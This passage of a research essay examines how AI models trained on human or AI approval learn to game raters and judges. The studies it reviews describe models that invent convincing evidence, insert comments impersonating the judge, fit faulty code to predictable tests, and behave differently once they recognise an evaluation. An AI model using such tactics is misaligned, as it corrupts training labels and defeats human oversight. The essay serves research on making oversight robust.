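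For each task, people then judged 250 answers from before training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per answer and could write and run their own tests. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

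| Wrong answers that people approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model based on public comparisons of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Raters who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not become careless.

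The trained models' arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read, so raters had to rely more on tests. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Some of the model's faulty programs later passed every test a rater wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Raters could test anything, much as a rater in free questioning can ask anything, but this freedom gave little protection because their tests were predictable.

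### Flaws in the training experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. In the story task, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story. The trained model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it, so there was little left to reward except plausible arguments.

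One of the original researchers defended the missing story by saying that Khan's human judges had not seen it either. But those judges had other help, including software that marked which quotations were genuine. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the judge hacking disappeared. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

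The programming result is less compromised but has a similar weakness. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read, even without any pressure to mislead them.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They dispute the size of the effect and the claim that it arises in ordinary training. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often raters would approve the corrected model's mistakes.

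*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports later results consistent with the original experiment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. In a shopping task, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and statements that were literally true but misleading. However, the experiment measured satisfaction, and a satisfied user may not have checked whether an answer is correct.

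### Judge hacking with fixed text

Experiments with AI judges show that a model can game a judge without conversing with it. Training against an AI judge is cheap enough to run for a long time, and if the tasks have known answers, researchers can compare the judge's approvals with the correct answers throughout training.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with difficult mathematics problems. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, with a smaller, frozen Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, it also read a critique from a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The same model acted as solver and critic and was trained in both roles.

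When the judge saw only the solution, it soon approved more answers even though fewer were correct. The model had learned to insert comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

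With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a laboratory without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may keep training long after the answers have started to get worse.

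This somewhat supports giving judges a written critique, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Even with a limit, the critic learned to raise trivial objections and rarely admitted that a solution was right, despite instructions to do so.

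Length is therefore a weak point for both kinds of help, but a stored critique is easier to keep short because a conversation's length depends partly on the rater. Limiting the assistant's total words per session would reduce this difference, but it might cut off a reply that would have revealed an error.

### More rounds and frozen critics

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a longer exchange helps. They weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to short verdicts, then let the model reply to the critique. The weakened judge performed best when it saw the solution, critique and reply, less well without the reply, and worst with the solution alone. The ordinary judge did no better with the reply.

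In these texts, the critic often invented quotations, and the model answered in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. The exchange still seems to have helped because each side exposed some of the other's false claims. A rater who questions a single assistant has no critic to expose the assistant's false claims.

One of their preliminary results also complicates the case for a separate, frozen critic. Training with one went no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the model. A frozen critic can't adapt when the model finds a kind of mistake that the critic misses. But Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment that selected the best of several outputs instead of training on them, in which rounds of criticism improved accuracy and optimizing the critic added little.

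Training the critic can also make judge hacking worse. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the answers became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms. They suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which had led the researchers to shorten its reasoning artificially. In both experiments, answers improved even while the critic learned to mislead. The labels get worse, which is a problem for a laboratory that wants to keep them as well as the trained model.

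Judge hacking also seems to generalize more easily than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of the problems, it did noticeably worse on new problems if it was rewarded for correct answers, but the drop was smaller if its reward came from the judge. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. If this applies to human raters, a tactic learned from a few hundred careless labels could affect a model's answers on all kinds of questions.

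### Better judges and worse judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied much smaller models solving school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and solution but no answer key. The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter policy (the model being trained) changed over 150 training steps under three judges from the same family.

| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
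|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% |
| 3 billion | 69% to 90% | 61% to 59% |
| 7 billion | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |

Training the same model on the true answers raised its accuracy by about five points, so it could have learned more mathematics than it did from the judges. With a model a third of that size, the middle judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% without any gain in accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because training the smaller model on true answers produced no detectable gain either.

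The largest judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Redoing the sum reveals the error, but a rater could easily miss it when reading a fluent solution. A rater would probably catch it by asking an assistant to repeat only the last step, or by reading a critique that mentioned it.

Across Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end of it. If human raters behave similarly, the method that gives more accurate labels before training may also be harder to game. But the judges were small AI models, and Wang could not fully separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of the gap in ability between judge and model.

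### Training one model against both kinds of rater

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model against both people who read a fixed critique and people who question an assistant, then compared how often each group approved the model's mistakes. The persuasion studies compared conversation with text, but the training was not the same in both. Wen and colleagues trained models on a proxy for human approval but gave raters no assistant. Kenton and colleagues, like Wang, used AI judges that read finished text.

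A direct comparison would start from one code-writing model and train a separate copy for each of four groups, following the arrangements at the start of this section. Comparing the groups that have a frozen helper with those that don't would show whether any extra gaming comes from conversation itself or from the trained model's part in it.

| Group | What the copy in training writes | What a separate, frozen model writes |
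|---|---|---|
| Critique, separate | The program | One critique |
| Critique, same model | The program and one critique | Nothing |
| Chat, separate | The program | Replies to the rater |
| Chat, same model | The program and replies to the rater | Nothing |

A fifth copy would learn directly from hidden tests, to show how much the model could have improved. As in the accuracy experiment, all groups would have the same amount of time and the same access to the code. The helper's total word allowance would also be the same for each group. The researchers would count the helper's factual claims too, because an effect of extra information could otherwise look like an effect of conversation.

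Reinforcement learning on chats produces many thousands of new conversations, and someone has to ask the questions in each one. A simulated rater could do it, but the model might then learn to exploit the simulator's habits instead of people's. A simpler first version could follow Hackenburg and colleagues by fitting a reward model to people's labels, generating 12 or more versions of every program, critique or reply, and using the one with the highest score. Real people would then ask all the questions. But this method can only pick from what the model already tends to write, so it would miss tactics that emerge gradually during training.

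### Measuring the gaming

The researchers would need a measure of correctness that training could not influence. They would run each program through a large set of hidden tests, including edge cases such as empty lists, and have experts review a sample of the passing programs without a time limit. The final measurement would use new problems and new raters. A detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify misleading answers would be a poor substitute, because Wen and colleagues found that such a detector was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code but little better than chance on their own model.

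The main measure would be the change in false approvals:

gaming = share of wrong programs approved after training − share approved before training

Both shares should cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. If training fixes the obvious bugs, the remaining bugs will be harder to spot, and false approvals could rise even if the model learned nothing about raters. Using the same problems reduces this effect, though a model can still replace an obvious bug with a subtle one. The fifth copy helps with this problem because any rise in its false approvals cannot come from learning to please raters.

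Suppose raters in the separate-critique group approved 30% of wrong programs before training and 40% after it, while those in the chat group, with the same model, went from 20% to 40%. Gaming would have raised false approvals by 10 points with the critique and 20 with the chat. A laboratory that measured only the final rates would miss this difference, and with further training the chat group might end up with the higher rate of false approvals.

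Detecting a ten-point difference between two such changes would take about 700 labels on wrong programs in each group before training and another 700 after it, and more if each rater labelled many programs. If 40% of the programs were wrong, each group would need about 1,750 labels in total before training and the same number after it. The researchers should also train at least three copies per group, since runs with the same settings can turn out differently. In one of Wang's combinations, three runs crossed the threshold for a badly fooled judge after 51, 88 and 90 steps, and a fourth had not crossed it after 150.

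Finally, new raters could judge programs from the trained model alongside replies from the original assistant, and the reverse. If the trained model's programs fooled raters whichever assistant replied, the model would have learned to write code whose mistakes are hard to spot, and freezing the assistant would not help. If only the trained assistant's replies fooled them, a laboratory could keep the conversations but use an assistant that isn't rewarded based on the raters' labels.

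## What is lost when the questions are standardized

A script ensures that every rater asks the same questions, but people can understand the same words differently. Survey researchers have run experiments on this problem and have argued for decades about what an interviewer may do when a respondent isn't sure what a question means.

Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, imagine a case in a US employment survey. An interviewer asks whether someone had more than one job last week. The respondent babysits for several families and asks whether that is one job or several. The official definition counts this as one job, but survey organizations disagree about whether the interviewer should say so.

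### Identical words or identical meaning

Fowler and Mangione made the case for standardized interviewing in 1990. In its strict form, the interviewer reads every question exactly as written and never explains it. If a respondent asks for help, the interviewer repeats the question or gives a neutral reply such as "Whatever it means to you." Because everyone hears the same words, differences between the answers should come from the respondents, not the interviewers. An interviewer who explains a question might steer the answer. According to *Quantitative conversations*, Fowler and Mangione added that scripts save time on interviews, training and coding, but thought household interviews still needed some unscripted conversation to build rapport.

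Suchman and Jordan, also writing in 1990, objected that respondents can understand the same words differently. In ordinary conversation, people keep talking until they believe they mean the same thing, but a standardized interview doesn't allow this. Suchman and Jordan wanted interviewers to explain a question in whatever words the respondent needed, without unduly influencing the answer. Survey researchers call this conversational interviewing.

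The dispute extends beyond surveys. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) list personality testing and job applicant selection among the fields where practitioners recommend fixed wording without explanations.

Supporters of standardized interviews judge a survey by how much answers vary from one interviewer to another, while supporters of conversational interviews judge it by whether answers fit the survey's definitions. *Promoting uniform question understanding in today's and tomorrow's surveys* defends the second measure on the grounds that accuracy most directly determines data quality. A survey can do well on one measure and badly on the other, just as raters can agree on a wrong label.

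### End tables and floor lamps

*Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) compared standardized and conversational interviewing in a laboratory. Respondents answered questions from government surveys over the telephone, based on fictional scenarios rather than their own lives, so the researchers knew every correct answer. The interviewers could not see the scenarios.

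In the study Conrad and Schober report in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, half the cases were straightforward, such as a receipt for an end table when the question was about household furniture. The other half were complicated, such as a receipt for a floor lamp, which the official definition excludes. Accuracy on straightforward cases was nearly perfect with both methods. On complicated cases it was 28% in standardized interviews and 87% in conversational ones, but the conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

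The value of conversation therefore depends on how often complicated cases occur. If they make up half of all cases, a gain of 59 points in accuracy on those cases raises overall accuracy by about 30 points. If they make up one case in 20, the same gain adds about 3 points, and the interviews still take longer.

A later laboratory experiment tested three techniques between the two original methods. In two of them, interviewers could explain a term only when asked, using the official words in one and their own in the other. In the third, they could explain whenever they thought it would help, but only in the official words. Accuracy on complicated cases was between that of the original two, and the interviews took more than twice as long as standardized ones. Each extra minute of conversation was associated with a 7% gain in accuracy.

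### The household survey

Cases as awkward as the floor lamp might be rare in real life. Conrad and Schober therefore had 20 professional interviewers telephone 227 people at home and ask them the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. Five questions were about housing, such as the number of bedrooms, and five were about purchases. The first interview was always standardized. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a standardized or a conversational second interview, with a different interviewer.

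| | Standardized second interview | Conversational second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 118 | 109 |
| Answers that changed from the first interview | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Listed purchases that fitted the official definitions | 57% | 95% |
| Median length | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

People repeated their answers more often in the standardized interviews. But 43% of the purchases they listed in those interviews did not fit the definitions in either week, so many people were probably repeating the same misunderstanding.

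Most of the changes in the conversational interviews were corrections. When people changed a purchase answer from "no" to "yes", 90% of the newly listed purchases fitted the definition. When they changed from "yes" to "no", only 21% of the purchases they dropped had fitted it. In the repeated standardized interviews, the corresponding figures were 47% and 52%, so those changes brought no clear improvement.

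Conrad and Schober had no receipts or official records to check the answers against. The conversational interviewers also warned people that the official definitions might differ from their own and encouraged them to ask for help. Some of the improvement may have come from that warning.

### Who started the explanations

The household survey supports free questioning less than its results first suggest, because respondents rarely asked for help. In a sample of 35 transcribed pairs of interviews, respondents in conversational interviews asked what a term meant on 6 of 165 questions. Interviewers explained the meaning of 143 questions, 137 of them without being asked.

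Conrad and Schober (2001), in *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification*, explain that people often don't realize their idea of a term differs from the survey's, so they see nothing to ask about. Similarly, the rater who approved the sales function was free to ask about empty lists but did not think of them.

In labeling, the assistant is usually better able than the rater to notice what the rater has missed. The survey experiments therefore support an assistant that volunteers information more than they support one that only answers questions. A laboratory could script this. For example, before the rater enters a label, the assistant could list the allowed inputs it has not yet discussed.

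Volunteering information takes time, and much of the information may be unnecessary. In the transcribed household interviews, 108 of the 143 explanations did not change the answer. In *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018) also found that interviewers gave explanations when respondents showed no sign of confusion.

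### Misunderstandings that better wording can prevent

Supporters of scripts can reply that the household survey's questions were badly worded. To address this objection, Conrad and Schober counted which parts of each definition people had misunderstood. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, which also include purchases that fitted the definition but came up in only one of a person's two interviews.

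| Question about | Misunderstandings | Parts of the definition involved | Share from the two most common parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 139 | 5 of 8 | 94% |
| Liquor for home use | 120 | 3 of 6 | 84% |
| Telephones and accessories | 213 | 6 of 6 | 64% |
| Home maintenance and repair | 291 | 15 of 17 | 35% |
| Furniture | 248 | 23 of 26 | 25% |

Better wording could fix most of the problems with the moving question. People had included their own travel costs or truck rental, but the question was meant to cover only professional movers' fees. Conrad and Schober suggest asking about "professional moving, not including your own transportation costs", which might have prevented 130 misunderstandings.

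The furniture question can't be fixed that way, because the misunderstandings involved almost every part of the definition. A question that covered all those parts would be too long to follow. The interviewer could ask about each part separately, but Conrad and Schober expect this to take at least as long as a conversation, and every respondent would have to answer all the questions, needed or not.

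A laboratory could do the same count before writing a script. Suppose raters in a trial wrongly approve 100 programs. If 80 of them fail on empty lists or negative numbers, two required questions could catch most of the errors. If the 100 programs fail for 60 different reasons, a short script will miss most of the errors, and raters will need some freedom to follow up on what looks odd in a particular program.

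The laboratory should also check that people follow the script. Conrad and Schober cite an organization whose interviewers departed from strict standardization between 4% and 36% of the time, depending on the question. Presenting the questions in software avoids this problem.

### What differences between interviewers cost

The main objection to conversational interviewing is that answers may depend on who conducts the interview. Survey statisticians measure this with rho, the intra-interviewer correlation, which shows how much more alike two answers are when the same interviewer collected them. A rho of zero means the choice of interviewer makes no difference.

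Even a small rho can greatly reduce a survey's precision. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects*, give the standard formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

Here m is the number of interviews per interviewer, and the design effect is the factor that multiplies the variance of an estimated average. If each interviewer does 50 interviews and rho is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A survey of 1,000 people by 20 interviewers would then be about as precise as 505 interviews with no interviewer effect.

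Rho can be much larger on sensitive subjects. In *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, 16 interviewers questioned 965 women in Zambia, or about 60 each, and rho was above 0.15 for most topics. A rho of 0.15 gives a design effect of almost 10, so the 965 interviews would give about as much information as 98 independent ones. The interviewer effect was smaller for simple questions and largest for subjects such as sexual behaviour and violence.

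A grant summary, *Decomposing Interviewer Variance in Standardized and Conversational Interviewing*, notes that differences between interviewers still appear in surveys that use standardized interviews. The household survey could not settle whether conversation makes these differences worse. Conrad and Schober found no significant differences between interviewers under either method, but they had only five interviewers per method in the second week and could not calculate rho.

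West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?*, tested this in a national face-to-face survey. Interviewers used either standardized or conversational interviewing to ask difficult questions, and the researchers could check the answers against official records. Conversational interviewing improved the answers and rarely raised rho. When rho did rise, the increase was small, and the reduction in bias outweighed the lost precision.

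Interviewers can also get different results because they persuade different kinds of people to take part. West, Conrad and colleagues (2017), in *Nonresponse and measurement error variance among interviewers in standardized and conversational interviewing*, separated this effect from errors in the answers and found that the errors tended to be the larger source of differences between interviewers in both standardized and conversational interviews.

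A method with a higher rho can still be more accurate. For example, suppose 20 interviewers each question 50 people, and the true share of people who bought furniture is 50%.

| | Standardized | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 5 points | 1 point |
| Rho | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Design effect | 1.49 | 2.47 |
| Standard error | 1.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Typical total error | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

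The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. A larger survey with more interviewers reduces only the standard error, so conversation's advantage in this example would grow with the size of the survey.

The same formula applies to raters, who often label far more items than an interviewer conducts interviews. If each rater labels 500 programs and rho is 0.02, the design effect for the overall approval rate is 10.98. The design effect is smaller for comparisons between two answers, because a rater's strictness cancels out.

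Like the reliability formula, the design effect reveals nothing about errors that all raters share because they use the same assistant.

### Where the comparison fails

In a survey, the respondent knows the facts and the interviewer has the official definitions. Conversation works because the interviewer can reliably pass those definitions on. In the transcribed household interviews, conversational interviewers offered definitions on 121 questions and gave accurate ones on 116. An assistant, by contrast, has no official text for deciding whether the sales function works.

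The survey evidence therefore applies best to questions about the labeling instructions, such as whether a failure on days without sales is serious enough to make a program "incorrect". A laboratory can write down the answers to such questions and make them available to any rater who asks. The evidence applies less well to questions about the program itself, which the assistant may answer incorrectly. Conrad and Schober also limited their conclusions to factual questions about nonsensitive subjects, so those conclusions do not cover preferences between two well-written answers.

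Survey respondents also hear the questions only once or twice, so they have no opportunity to practise, and they gain nothing by giving a particular answer. A model may encounter the same script thousands of times in training and earn a reward whenever the rater approves, so it can learn judge hacking suited to that script.

A predictable question does little harm if the only way to pass is to do the work. If raters always run the function on an empty list, the model will learn to handle empty lists, but it may learn to handle only the inputs that raters test. Questions whose answers the rater cannot check independently are riskier. If a script asks whether a claim covers every input, the model may just learn which reply leads to approval.

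### Models that recognize a test

A model might also recognize the script as a test without saying so, in which case the transcript may give an auditor no sign of it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research group IAPS, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on tests of models before their release.

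Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether it does at OpenAI, using AI agents that ran into warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

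Another experiment found that one added sentence had a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice told models that their task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's share fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence hinted at the benchmark's purpose, which may explain why it had more effect than a bare announcement did at OpenAI. But the experiment used only one environment, and peralice describes the work as tentative.

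Anthropic's figures don't show how large the effect of test awareness is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, but reported little about how those choices changed.

These experiments tested agents, not assistants answering a rater's questions. If assistants react similarly, the main danger of a script is that its questions reveal what the rater is checking. Free questioning has this danger too, because a rater who asks about refunds also reveals a concern. But a script reveals the same concerns in every session, so the assistant has many more chances to learn to exploit them during training.

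### How long a sealed pool stays secret

Drawing questions at random from a pool makes the questions in any one session unpredictable, but over many sessions the model will encounter all of them. Suppose software draws 6 questions from a pool of 40 for each session. The chance that a particular question has not come up after 20 sessions is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so the model has probably encountered 38 or 39 of the 40. After 10,000 sessions, each question will have come up about 1,500 times. Training will have had ample opportunity to fit the model's answers to the pool, even though the pool is still secret from outsiders.

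A laboratory can test whether a model has learned the standard questions by splitting the question pool at random before training and using only one half for training labels. After training, raters check new programs with questions from both halves. Suppose the pass rates for the two halves were equal before training, but the model now passes 95% of checks with the training questions and 82% with the reserved ones. The 13-point gap would suggest that the model had learned the training questions and not just how to write better programs. Once the laboratory uses the reserved questions in training, it needs new ones for this test.

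Even a new question can reveal its purpose when the rater asks it. Software should therefore draw the questions only after the model has submitted its program, so the model can't change the program in response. The model may still adapt its replies, so the rater should run the code whenever possible.

Raters can help add questions to the reserve. A script could end by letting the rater ask one question of their own, which the software would log along with the reply and any change to the label. If the question exposed an error, an editor would make it general enough to use with other programs and then add it to the reserve. This would also let raters pursue doubts that the script does not cover.
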